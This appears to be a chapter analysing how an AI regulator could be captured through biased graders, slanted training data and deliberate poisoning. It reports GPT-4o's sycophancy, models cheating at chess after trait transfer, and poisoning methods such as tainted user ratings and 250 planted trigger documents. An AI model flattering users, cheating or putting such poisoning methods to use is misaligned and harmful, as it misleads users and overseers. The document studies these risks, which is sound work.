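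Leaver tested the idea on the commissions that regulate electricity prices in US states. She reasoned that if companies were bribing regulators, longer terms of office should mean fewer price reviews when costs were falling, since regulators who stayed longer would be cheaper to bribe. Longer terms should instead mean more reviews if regulators were avoiding criticism, because a regulator with years left to serve worries less about her next job. The records fitted the second prediction. Where operating costs were lowest, moving from a five-year to a six-year term was associated with a rise of about 12 percentage points in the chance of a review. The extra year was also associated with savings of roughly $20 a year for the average household.

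Leaver presents her theory as a rival to capture. It also falls outside informational capture, because the company threatens the regulator without changing her beliefs. The regulator may know that prices are too high, and a longer term in office would let her act on what she knows.

Feedback training changes the model itself, so the lenient answer becomes the one the steward tends to give, and it may not be withholding a stricter one. Even if all the graders left, it would keep giving the answers they liked until someone retrained it.

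### How grades change a model

Feedback training makes a model more likely to give answers that score well, and graders' preferences may be only part of the score. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The weight given to each signal affects which answers the model learns to give.

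A mild preference among graders can become a strong tendency in the model. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses an idealised version of this training, which multiplies the odds of one answer over another by e^(*β*Δ), where Δ is the difference between the two answers' scores and *β* measures how strongly the training favours high scores.

Suppose that before training, the steward is equally likely to call swollen livers in rats a warning sign or a harmless adaptation, and 60 per cent of graders prefer the reassuring answer. Scores fitted to their choices give that answer a lead of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. With *β* = 1, the trained steward gives the reassuring answer 60 per cent of the time. With *β* = 5, it does so 88 per cent of the time, although 40 per cent of graders preferred the other answer.

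The model's existing knowledge offers some protection. If the steward had started with only a 1 per cent chance of giving the reassuring answer, the stronger training would have raised it to about 7 per cent. Grades therefore have the most effect on questions where the model was unsure, which for a regulator are likely to be the disputed ones.

### One dishonest grader

The graders in that example were honest. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, studied what happens when graders misreport their preferences to steer the system. In their model, *k* graders each compare pairs of outcomes, and the system tries to learn the policy with the highest average value to them. A method is strategyproof if no grader can gain by misreporting, whatever the others do.

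Their simplest example has only two graders, one who cares only about producers' costs and one who cares only about health. The steward must choose between two policies. The balanced policy is worth ½ to each grader, while the cheap policy is worth ¾ to the cost grader and nothing to the health grader. If both mark honestly, the balanced policy wins by 1 to ¾. But the cost grader can mark as if he disliked health protection as much as he likes low costs. His mark for the balanced policy then falls from ½ to 0, which lowers its total to ½, so the cheap policy wins and he gets ¾ instead of ½.

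Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that the damage can be far worse under one existing method. They constructed a case in which a single dishonest grader reduces the value of the learned policy almost to zero, however many graders there are and however much data they supply. This grader disagrees strongly with everyone else and exaggerates his views on a feature nobody cares about. For example, graders may not mind which template an assessment uses. If the lenient assessments happen to share one template, a grader who praises it extravagantly will meet no opposition, because the others have expressed no view on it.

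Ordinary feedback training has a similar weakness. The survey *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes it as an implicit Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option a point for each option a voter ranks below it. Voters can gain under this rule by ranking a strong rival to their favourite last. For example, a grader might want the solvent approved without conditions, be willing to accept approval with a strict limit, and think a ban would be absurd. He might still rank the strict limit below the ban, because the limit is more likely to beat his favourite.

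### Why no method is both honest and good

Kleine Buening and colleagues showed that no feedback training method can guarantee both that graders gain nothing by lying and that it finds the best policy. They treated the training as an election in which the graders are voters and the possible policies are candidates, and applied the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from the 1970s. As they use it, the theorem says that a voting rule under which nobody can gain by lying must either always follow one particular voter or always choose between the same two candidates.

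If a rule always follows one grader, the others may want the opposite of what that grader wants. If it only considers two policies, both may be nearly worthless to everybody. In the worst case, any strategyproof method delivers at most 1/*k* of the value of the best policy, where *k* is the number of graders. With five graders that is a fifth, and that share shrinks as more graders are added. The theorem concerns the worst pattern of preferences, so it doesn't show that a real panel would do this badly.

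*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) takes random dictatorship as its main example of a strategyproof method. The system picks one grader at random and does what that grader wants. No grader has a reason to lie, because his answer matters only if he is picked, and then a lie would hurt him. But a country might reasonably refuse to settle by lottery how much solvent its citizens breathe.

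### The median rule

The theorem assumes that graders may have any preferences. Lying is easier to prevent if their preferences follow a simple pattern. Suppose the graders are choosing how strict the steward should be on a scale from 0 to 10, and each grader has a favourite point and likes other points less the further they are from it. The steward can then use the median, which is the middle answer when all the answers are put in order.

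If five graders' true views are 4, 6, 6, 7 and 7, both the average and the median are 6. If the first grader reports 0 instead of 4, the average falls to 5.2, which is closer to what he wants, but the median stays at 6. He could report any number up to 6 without moving the median, and a higher number would move it further from his own view. The graders at 7 can't gain by exaggerating either, since the median would stay at 6 if they reported 10.

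Kleine Buening and colleagues extended this idea to feedback training. Their method estimates each grader's preferences separately, takes the median on each feature of the policy, and then chooses the policy that does best under the least favourable medians consistent with the data. Because the estimates are imperfect, a grader can still gain a little by lying, but the maximum gain roughly halves when graders make four times as many comparisons. With enough graders and enough data from each, the method also approaches the best policy.

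This avoids the earlier theorem by assuming, among other things, that the system can adjust each feature of its policy independently of the others. That assumption fits the steward badly. A regulator usually can't do this, because a stricter limit on the solvent also raises the producers' costs. The method also requires a record of which grader gave which mark, whereas ordinary feedback training often pools the marks.

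The most important assumption for capture that Kleine Buening and colleagues make is that the graders are representative of the population whose preferences the system should follow. Suppose that two of the graders who favoured 6 leave, and the government replaces them with two who favour 4. The views are now 4, 4, 4, 7 and 7, so the median is 4. The steward becomes two points more lenient even though every grader is telling the truth.

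The average would have fallen only to 5.2, the same figure that the lie produced earlier, but the three lenient graders could bring it down to exactly 4 by each reporting 2. A determined majority on a slanted panel can therefore get what it wants under either rule, although it has to lie only under the average.

Choosing the graders therefore matters more than keeping them honest. A producer could offer the government its own toxicologists free of charge, and they could mark every answer in good faith, without any coaching. If a panel with no stake in the result would have settled on 6, this meets the definition of informational capture even though nobody intended it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes the general point that labels pooled from an unrepresentative group of contractors don't represent society's preferences.

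### Who the graders are

AI companies already buy this kind of expertise on a large scale, often through intermediaries. One of the largest, Mercor, places tens of thousands of doctors, lawyers, social workers and other professionals in part-time contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, according to Bloomberg Law's *Getting Paid to Teach AI to Take Your Job* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Mercor hired 30,000 contractors in 2025, about 80 per cent of them in the United States. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports a rate of $400 an hour for a civil rights attorney.

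Besides picking the better of two answers, these experts write the criteria for grading them. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, follows a writer who joined several hundred people on a Mercor project. They invented questions that a user might ask, wrote an ideal answer to each, and listed in detail what made it ideal. AI companies want such lists because a computer can check whether a program runs but has no similar test for a good financial analysis. If another AI then grades answers against the list, whoever wrote it influences far more grades than any single grader could. A producer might therefore benefit more from one line in the list, such as that a good assessment "avoids alarmist language", than from a thousand slanted grades.

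Nobody told the writer whose AI she was training, and her managers referred only to "the client". This secrecy makes strategic grading somewhat harder, since people can't easily steer a system they can't identify. It doesn't correct for a professional outlook that the graders share. Some graders could also see through it. A toxicologist asked to grade draft licences for solvents could probably guess where the grades were going.

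Some professions have had much more say than others. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* finds that a set of 29 AI benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models, includes tasks from 208 of 923 occupations. These include 29 of the 36 occupations in computing and mathematics, but only 15 of 60 in science and 12 of 89 among healthcare practitioners. The map covers tests, not training, and may miss tests that developers keep private. Still, a government would probably find fewer established standards of good work in toxicology than in programming, and might have to accept whatever the available toxicologists wrote.

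The intermediaries have their own interests. Foody (2026), Mercor's chief executive, writes in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that AI laboratories and large companies draw on the same expert network and evaluation methods, and that "What we learn on one side makes us better on the other." In the steward's country, one intermediary could supply toxicologists to grade the steward while helping producers train the AI that writes their licence applications.

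That conflict is weaker than the one in Gujarat, where each plant chose and paid its own auditor. An AI laboratory wants accurate grades and can drop a firm that supplies bad ones. These reports show that a few firms select many of the graders, and that graders and outsiders may know little about the arrangement. None of the reports describes an expert who slanted grades to help an employer.

### Whether many graders cancel out

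One biased grader among thousands sometimes has little effect. When the first grader reported 0 instead of 4, he moved the average of five graders by 0.8 points, but he would have moved the average of a thousand by only 0.004.

Honest mistakes also cancel out if they are independent. If each grader's error has a standard deviation of 2 points, the average error of 100 graders has a standard deviation of 0.2, and that of 10,000 graders has a standard deviation of 0.02. But if all the graders are also one point too lenient, perhaps because they trained in the same companies, adding more graders leaves the average one point too lenient while making it look more certain.

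Shapira and colleagues looked for such a shared bias in models that score answers for feedback training. They added a user's mistaken view to factual questions, for example by having the user suggest a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The responses that agreed scored higher on average on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. When they picked the highest-scoring response from increasingly large batches, agreement with the mistake rose on those questions and fell on the rest.

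So grades made the answers more truthful on most questions and less truthful on a large minority. The bias favoured whoever was asking, not an industry. But a licence applicant asserts that the solvent is safe, so a steward with this bias would lean towards applicants. Shapira and colleagues also suggest that graders may favour answers that match their own beliefs. If so, toxicologists who regard mild liver changes as harmless would reward a steward that agreed with them.

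OpenAI met a similar problem in a system with a vast number of graders. In April 2025 an update made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. Among other changes, the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

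No one captured GPT-4o, since its users had no common plan. OpenAI also can't say how much of the change came from their ratings. Still, the large number of ChatGPT users didn't cancel out their bias. Many people like to hear that they are right, and adding more of them doesn't remove the preference.

Careless grading may be biased in one direction even when it looks random. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often give ratings without having a real opinion. In two sets of feedback data, they found that graders' inconsistency was systematic. When they removed the most inconsistent graders, the majority verdict on whether a response was harmful flipped for 18.6 per cent of prompts. This shows that the careless graders hadn't cancelled each other out, though not that the remaining graders were right.

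### One user's ratings

The reply also assumes that many people grade the same thing. A steward might deal with thousands of substances, and only a handful of graders might grade an answer about solvents and hearing. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tested how far one ordinary user could change a model by rating its answers. The user had no access to the training system and couldn't plant documents in the model's pretraining data.

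The researchers simulated the user's ratings, mixed them with ordinary feedback and trained small open models on the result. Their main results come from Zephyr-7B, and they checked these on Qwen 2.5-7B. The standard test used 2,000 ratings, 10 per cent of them tainted. After training, Zephyr chose a false statement about an imaginary animal over a true one up to 65 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent before. For false financial news, the figure rose from 34 to about 81 per cent. The model's score on a general knowledge test barely changed, so a routine check of its abilities would not have revealed the problem.

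Diluting the tainted ratings helped little. With 100 of them among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false news 73 per cent of the time. Hillel and colleagues suggest that this is because the ordinary ratings concerned other subjects, such as recipes and essays, and so didn't contradict the false ones about the stock market.

The effects were much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. It wrote insecure code in 60 per cent of its solutions, but for the imaginary animals and the false news it mostly went back to its earlier answers, even when 40 per cent of the ratings were tainted. In a preliminary test with 10,000 ratings, half of them tainted, it gave false answers only 16 per cent of the time. A second training method also produced much lower figures. These were small models, and commercial developers may filter ratings in ways the study couldn't examine. A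 single user would probably struggle to make a large steward assert something it had good reason to disbelieve. Nudging it between two answers it already found plausible looks easier, and many licensing decisions involve that kind of choice.

### Grades that decide which system stays

Grades can also shape a steward without training it. If a government tries several versions and keeps the one with the best marks, it selects for pleasing the graders. This can happen even if the steward, unlike Leaver's regulator, doesn't care about its reputation.

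The GPT-4o update was selected in this way. Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, but some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy at that stage. It released the update on the strength of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision. It has promised to give more weight to expert judgment. That seems sensible for a chatbot, but in a country where most experts work for the producers, it could worsen an AI steward's capture.

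Developers compete for high scores on Chatbot Arena, a website where anyone can ask a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some companies had tested many versions privately and published only the score they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing its Llama 4 models. Even if 27 versions are equally good and their scores differ only by chance, the best score will tend to be about two standard deviations above the average.

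To measure the advantage, the researchers entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069. Two different versions of another model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine competitors between them. Arena, which runs the site, replied that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped and that any developer could test privately. It also said that picking the best of 50 versions would add only about 11 points, which would fade as new votes came in. Both sides have a stake, since several of the researchers work for Cohere, which enters its own models on the site, and Arena was defending its product.

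Arena's reply deals fairly well with luck, but not with real differences in how well versions please the voters, which new votes would confirm. Arena regards selecting on those differences as a benefit, because it helps developers find their best models. For a steward, the "best" version would be the one that the graders liked most. If they liked leniency, further grading would only confirm the choice of a lenient version.

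Access to past votes may also help developers. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the data from the site, whereas 83 models with downloadable weights together received less than a third. When the researchers raised the share of such data in a model's training from zero to 70 per cent, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena objects that an AI judges that test, so the result may not carry over to human voters. If it does, a developer with the fullest record of the graders' past marks could produce a steward that suited the graders especially well without regulating any better.

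A few votes can decide a close ranking even when many thousands are cast. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) searched for the most influential votes on Chatbot Arena and found that removing 2 of 57,477 changed which model came first. This was a worst case, because the top two models were almost level and the researchers chose the votes with full knowledge of the results. A dishonest voter wouldn't have that knowledge, but Huang and colleagues cite another study in which a few hundred rigged votes among 1.7 million changed the top rankings.

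MT-bench, a smaller test with 80 carefully designed questions and expert graders, was much steadier. Huang and colleagues had to remove 92 of its 3,355 votes to change the leader. They suggest that the experts and the better questions explain the difference, which is a good reason to use both. But this steadiness only measures how clearly the votes favour one model, and experts with the same blind spot would vote alike. If the same producers had trained every toxicologist on the steward's panel, removing a few of their votes would probably not change the result.

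## A worldview absorbed from training sources

Toxicologists who share a blind spot usually learned it from the same teachers, employers or textbooks. An AI steward could pick it up from those textbooks during pretraining, before anyone had graded its answers. Human regulators also take on the outlook of the people around them. Some of the ways this happens work only on humans, but others might also work on a language model.

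### Identity, status and relationships

Kwak tries to explain why US bank regulators so often favoured the banks in the years before the 2007–2009 financial crisis. Officials may have hoped for jobs in the industry, but they may also have sincerely believed that free financial markets were good for the public. He traces such beliefs partly to what he calls identity, status and relationships.

Identity matters because people trust members of their own group, even when an experimenter has sorted them into groups at random. In 2010 the team setting up a new consumer protection agency visited a large financial institution, where an executive introduced himself to someone he took for one of the visitors. The person replied, "No, I'm one of you," and explained that they worked for a bank regulator.

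People more readily adopt the ideas of someone with high status, even on subjects unrelated to the source of that status. For example, bank regulators had to decide whether banks could set their own capital using value-at-risk models, which estimate statistically how much a bank might lose. The old rules treated every mortgage as half as risky as every commercial loan, which everyone knew was wrong. Nobody had tested the theory behind the models in practice, but famous economists supported it, and some regulators may not have understood the mathematics well enough to judge it for themselves.

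People find it harder to act against those they meet regularly. A blogger who attended a briefing at the US Treasury, where the only material benefit was cookies, wrote that he left with more sympathy for the officials and so had been "corrupted, a little". Banks meet regulators far more often than consumer groups do. In early 2011 the head of the agency that oversees derivatives said that probably more than 90 per cent of its 475 recent meetings had been with large institutions or corporations.

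Kwak admits that cultural capture is very hard to prove, because an official's belief always has several possible explanations, and cultural influences mostly strengthen beliefs that respectable arguments also support. Laboratory experiments can separate the causes, but he doubts that anyone could do the same for real policy.

Capture through relationships has the weakest counterpart in a language model. An AI steward doesn't share a social circle with a producer's lawyer or dread an awkward meeting. But the imbalance in contact does carry over, because a model learns most from whoever has written most.

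Suppose the pretraining data contain 10,000 passages on mild liver changes in rats, and 9,000 of them call the changes harmless. Since the penalty in pretraining is −log *p*, the model gets its lowest average penalty, about 0.33, by giving "harmless" a probability of 90 per cent. If it gave 50 per cent, as though the question were open, its average penalty would be 0.69, so training would push it towards 90. The 90 per cent reflects how often the passages call the changes harmless rather than how likely that is to be true, and all 9,000 passages might go back to the same two studies.

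A model also learns who tends to write what. It might predict the word "harmless" in a producer's handbook and "worrying" in a health charity's leaflet. It therefore learns several outlooks, and both later training and the wording of a question affect which one appears in its answer.

Identity's influence on regulators carries over to AI models in one respect. Kwak notes that officials who see themselves as stewards of efficient markets make different decisions from those who see themselves as defenders of the "little guy". A model lacks an official's social ties, but training text about AI can affect how it behaves. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that models whose pretraining included extra discussion of well-behaved AI behaved better themselves. A steward trained on many descriptions of regulators as partners of industry might similarly come to act like one, though nobody seems to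 have tested this.

The counterpart to status is deference to text that sounds authoritative. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) provides the closest evidence. It tested whether models changed their answers to follow planted cues, such as an answer suggested by the user. Models that had only been pretrained almost never did. In the one series of models that allowed a comparison between successive training stages, the rate at which the model abandoned answers it knew rose from 5.3 to 57.7 per cent after the first round of training as an assistant.

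So this kind of deference seems to come mostly from helpfulness training rather than from pretraining text. But the cues didn't test prestige, and a model that has only been pretrained may make less use of anything in its instructions. A steward could still give too much weight to a journal article because of its style, but these results don't show that it would.

### State media in the training data

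Kwak couldn't train the same official twice on different books, but researchers can do this with a language model. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) includes such an experiment in its six studies of how government control of the media affects AI. Five of the studies concern China, where the state scripts some news articles and selects others for wide distribution.

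In the first study, they collected about 730,000 such articles and searched for matching sequences of words in CulturaX, an open collection of web text for training language models. More than 3.1 million of its Chinese documents, or 1.64 per cent, matched, which is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, as many as 24 per cent matched. Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer who blocked those sites would still take in most of the state's phrasing.

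Companies don't disclose what their commercial models were trained on, so the second study tested what the models had memorised. The researchers picked 1,000 20-word phrases that were distinctive of the state's articles and gave several Claude and GPT models the first half of each. The models completed between 3 and almost 10 per cent of them nearly word for word. They did at least as well on these as on phrases common in other Chinese web text, which suggests that they had been trained on the state's articles or copies of them.

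In the third study, the training experiment, the researchers used Llama 2 13b, a fairly small model that had been trained on very little Chinese. They trained one copy on scripted Chinese news, another on state-controlled but unscripted Chinese news on similar topics, and a third on ordinary Chinese web pages. They then gave each copy the same training in following instructions, in English. An AI judge compared the copies' answers about Chinese politics with those of the original model, so a score of 50 per cent would mean no change.

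After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80 per cent of the time when questioned in Chinese. The other texts also made its answers more favourable, but to a lesser degree. The original model answered yes when asked whether China was an autocracy. After training on 64,000 scripted articles, it called China a democratic country, while the copy trained on ordinary web pages still called China an autocracy. The effect spread to other languages, most strongly to those that share written characters with simplified Chinese, such as Japanese.

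If commercial models have learned from state media in the same way, their answers should be more favourable to China's government in Chinese than in English. In the fourth study, nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in both languages, after translation to hide the original language. They judged the answer originally in Chinese more favourable 75.3 per cent of the time for questions about China and 52.8 per cent of the time for other questions, which is about what guessing would produce. The same pattern appeared in four commercial models when an AI judged the answers, with rates from 69 per cent for Claude Sonnet to 88 per cent for Claude Opus. The pattern held in the fifth study, which used questions people had put to ChatGPT or to Chinese question-and-answer sites.

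The sixth study covered 37 other countries, each home to at least 70 per cent of the speakers of its official language. The less press freedom a country had, the more the models favoured its government when answering in its language rather than in English. For the countries with the freest press, answers in the two languages were about equally favourable, or the English ones were slightly more so.

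### Whether language alone could explain it

People writing in Chinese might be kinder to China than people writing in English, even if no official had told them what to write. Waight and colleagues say their main task is to separate this possibility from state influence. Their training experiment helps distinguish the two, because scripted articles had more effect on the model than other news about similar events. But ordinary Chinese web pages also made the model more favourable to China, so part of the gap in commercial models may have nothing to do with the state.

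The 37-country study provides stronger evidence that models didn't simply pick up people's affection for their own country. Answers in Turkmen favoured Turkmenistan more than answers in Danish favoured Denmark, whereas patriotism alone should have produced similar results in both. The pattern didn't appear when the researchers asked about the United States or China instead, so it didn't reflect a generally friendlier tone in some languages. For most models, using Spanish or Chinese instead of English as the language of comparison made little difference. Still, countries with little press freedom differ from others in many ways, and a correlation across 37 countries can't rule out every other cause.

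Waight and colleagues concede that no single study is decisive and that each has other, possibly more benign, explanations. In the training experiment, the state's articles came last, and later material tends to have more influence. Nobody outside the companies knows how closely this resembles the way they train commercial models. A direct test would need a large commercial model trained without state media, and none is available.

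Because the commercial models in the original studies are now old, Waight and colleagues reran the memory test, the Chinese-English comparison and the cross-country study on newer models. The main findings held, so greater capability had evidently not removed the pattern. The newer models also completed far more of the state's phrases from memory.

The researchers believe the influence on AI has so far been indirect and unintentional. Governments controlled the news to influence people, and developers then collected it because it was plentiful and free. If learning from this material led a steward to repeatedly decide matters in the Chinese government's favour, that would be unplanned capture.

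### Campaigns aimed at the models

Some states now appear to be doing this on purpose. The Pravda network uses AI tools to publish millions of pro-Kremlin articles, and AI systems already cite its pages in live answers. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit by DFRLab, a research group at the US think tank the Atlantic Council, concludes that the network is almost certainly trying to influence language models' output. DFRLab searched Common Crawl, a public web archive that supplies much of the text for training AI, and found 37 articles from the network's English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later.

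DFRLab expects this to skew future models. But each monthly edition of Common Crawl holds roughly 2 billion items, and developers filter it before training. The group also couldn't test whether any model had absorbed the articles, because it used Llama 3.1 405B, whose training data end in December 2023, before most of the articles existed.

Its tests of older campaigns gave mixed results. The model could recite almost word for word an article by RT, the Russian state broadcaster, about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had saved that article at least 17 times in 2023. Common Crawl also held nearly 10,000 pages from a site run by Doppelgänger, another Russian campaign, but the model reproduced none of the material that DFRLab tried. Many pages from Glassbridge, a pro-Chinese network, were archived without their text, which loads only in a browser, though some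 press releases on the same sites were saved. DFRLab concludes that success varies greatly and "often by chance".

A model can also recite an article without believing it. One that has memorized the RT article might still explain that its claims are false, just as a historian can quote propaganda.

Deliberate poisoning may take very few documents. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They planted documents that taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. A hundred documents weren't enough, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up only 0.00016 per cent of the largest models' training text. Earlier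 work had assumed that an attacker would need a fixed share of the data, which would make bigger models harder to poison.

DFRLab cites this result as evidence that 250 malicious documents can compromise a large model's answers, which goes further than the experiment did. Souly and colleagues tested narrow responses to a trigger, such as gibberish or a switch into German, and didn't try to change a model's opinions. They also didn't test whether the effect would survive the later training that turns a model into a commercial assistant. DFRLab says only a full retrain can repair a poisoned model, but Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened the one trigger they tested this way.

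An opinion is probably harder to plant in a model than a trigger phrase. A made-up phrase appears nowhere else in the training data, so nothing contradicts the poisoned documents. An article claiming that a common solvent is harmless competes with everything else in the data about that solvent. Consistent with this, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, planted favourable attitudes in models and found that the strength of the effect depended on the share of the data that was biased, not the number of biased examples.

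A new product's name is more like a made-up phrase. When a producer launches a solvent under a new name, its own press releases, safety sheets and conference papers may be the first few hundred documents to mention it. The producer could then influence what the steward learns about the solvent without poisoning its training data. The steward might finish pretraining before independent scientists publish on the solvent.

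### Traits that pass through unrelated data

An outlook might even reach a model through text that never mentions the subject. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) had a "teacher" model that preferred owls write sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. The version published in Nature, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, reports the same effect with a teacher that misbehaved in many ways.

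The effect appeared when the two models had started as copies of the same model, which suggests a partial explanation. Teaching the first copy to like owls slightly changes its parameters and therefore the numbers it writes. Training the second copy to imitate those numbers tends to shift its parameters in the same direction, so it comes to like owls too. Nature Asia noted that the mechanism remains unclear and that the first experiments used simple traits, such as favourite animals and trees.

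Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attribute it to LoRA, a training method that freezes the original parameters and trains a small addition to them. In their tests the effect was weak if the addition was too small or too large, and it disappeared when they trained all the parameters. It also depended on context. One student named the wolf in about 50 per cent of its answers when given the same opening instruction as in training, but in only 13 per cent with none.

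Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, showed that more complicated traits can pass between models too. They made a teacher that cheated at computer chess and trained students on its number sequences. The students tried to cheat in 58.3 per cent of games, compared with 10.9 per cent for the original model. In another test, the teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. The student did so for 23.5 per cent of such prompts, though its training examples contained no names or French. But every student in these experiments was trained with LoRA, so the results don't answer Nief and colleagues' main objection.

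Removing suspicious texts one at a time may not stop this kind of transfer, but examining the whole dataset can still reveal signs of bias. In *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, Jürß and Liò (2026) averaged the meanings of all the answers in a dataset, subtracted the average for clean answers to the same questions, and listed the 20 topics closest to the result. The list included a topic related to the hidden bias 97 per cent of the time when they had an unbiased copy of the model that wrote the data, but only 57 per cent of the time when they didn't know which model it was. Their datasets consisted entirely of biased answers, so a small amount of bias in a large dataset would probably be harder to find.

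For the chemicals steward, the main risk comes when the government replaces it, because developers increasingly use one model to write training data for the next. Suppose the government discovered that its steward had absorbed the producers' outlook, then built a new one from the same base model and used the old steward to write practice exercises for it. The new steward might still absorb the outlook even if the government deleted every exercise that mentioned chemistry. If Nief and colleagues are right, training all the new steward's parameters would prevent this, though it would be safer to start from a different model and write new exercises without the old steward.

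### Whether later training removes an outlook

A developer might hope to correct what a model absorbed from its training data by training it further. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) measured how much opposing material it took to rebalance versions of three small models that already had preferences of different strengths, for example between political parties. In the Llama model it plotted, a second round of training on a nearly even mix of example answers removed both strong and weak preferences.

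Other methods worked less well. When the later training combined two techniques that reward preferred answers, 7 of the 11 versions of one model never reached balance, and neither did 3 versions of a second model. Every version of the third model did. Developers can't assume that a remedy for one model will work on another.

Pretraining data can still affect a model's behaviour after later training. *Alignment Pretraining* compared models that had different pretraining but identical later training, which reduced bad behaviour in all of them. Afterwards, the model pretrained on extra material about well-behaved AI misbehaved in 9 per cent of tests, compared with 34 per cent for one with ordinary pretraining. But a model pretrained on extra material about badly behaved AI also misbehaved less than the ordinary one. The paper links this result to earlier evidence that seeing bad behaviour early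 makes it easier to train away. If the same holds for opinions, hiding all the producers' arguments from a steward might be a mistake, since it would be harder to teach the steward what was wrong with them.

Studies have also reached different conclusions about whether beliefs last when developers plant them deliberately by training a model on specially written documents after pretraining. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) cites one study in which the effects of this training could persist through later reinforcement learning and another in which they tended to disappear when the model learned to reason at length.

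Training can also change what a model says without removing the leanings behind it. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) compared Llama 3.1 before and after the training that made it an assistant. It concludes that this training produced neutral answers but left the model's internal partisan structure intact. The finding covers only one model and concerns politics, but a steward might similarly describe the evidence on a solvent in balanced language and still set the limit using absorbed assumptions about which doses count as low.

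### A literature written by producers

Waight and colleagues argue that companies and interest groups could influence models the way states do. They found signs of such influence outside the news media in a small study of public health information about vaccination schedules. They expect an institution to have the most influence if it produces a lot of one kind of text, phrases its main ideas consistently, and writes in a language that few others use and that is rare in the training data.

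The producers in the steward's country meet the first condition, since their scientists wrote much of the technical literature. They probably meet the second, because toxicology reports use stock phrases, and "adaptive change" is an easier pattern to learn than a dozen ways of expressing doubt. The third condition fits less well. Technical writing on toxicology is scarce and has few outside authors, but it isn't in a separate language. A steward could connect it with medical textbooks, court records and news reports about sick workers, which describe some of the same harms in ordinary words.

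The literature is also more useful than propaganda. A paper that wrongly dismisses swollen livers may still report the measurements correctly, and a capable steward could see from them that the paper's conclusion is wrong. If developers deleted every paper with a producer's name on it, they would lose much of what anyone knows about solvents along with the slant.

Feedback training might make things worse, because producers also employ most of the graders. If pretraining leaves the steward 90 per cent likely to call a mild liver change harmless, and 60 per cent of graders prefer that answer, the stronger version of feedback training considered earlier (*β* = 5) raises the probability to about 99 per cent. If 60 per cent of graders preferred the cautious answer instead, the probability would fall to about 54 per cent, so feedback would undo most, but not all, of what the steward had absorbed.

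Developers could add opposing texts instead, but they would have to decide how many. An even mix is a reasonable aim for a chatbot discussing political parties, whereas on liver damage one side may be right. Opposing texts could also be hard to find, because independent toxicologists have written comparatively little in this country. An AI could write more, but if it learned from the producers' literature, it might repeat that literature's assumptions even when asked to argue against it.

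Someone has at least argued against the producers' view on swollen livers, but nobody has published anything on whether the solvent damages hearing. Developers therefore have no slanted passages on hearing to find and no opposing ones to add. The steward could still consider the question if its training data showed that similar solvents harm hearing. If the data covered only livers, kidneys and cancer, the steward might treat those three as the complete list of things to check.

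## How capture is detected in human institutions

A gap like the missing hearing data would also be hard to notice in a human agency. But people have looked for capture in human regulators for decades, and the results of that work show how much of it anyone can expect to find.

### What an accuser should have to show

Carpenter and Moss turn their definition of capture into a three-part standard of proof. Someone alleging capture needs a testable account of the public interest, evidence that policy shifted away from it and toward a special interest, and evidence that the special interest intended the shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

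In the solvent example, an accuser might say that a limit of 40 kilograms a day would have protected the neighbours at reasonable cost, that the agency set 60, and that the producer's hand-picked studies explain most of the difference. A critic could reply that 40 would have closed the plant for little gain in health, that the agency had planned on 60 from the start, or that nobody at the agency had read the studies.

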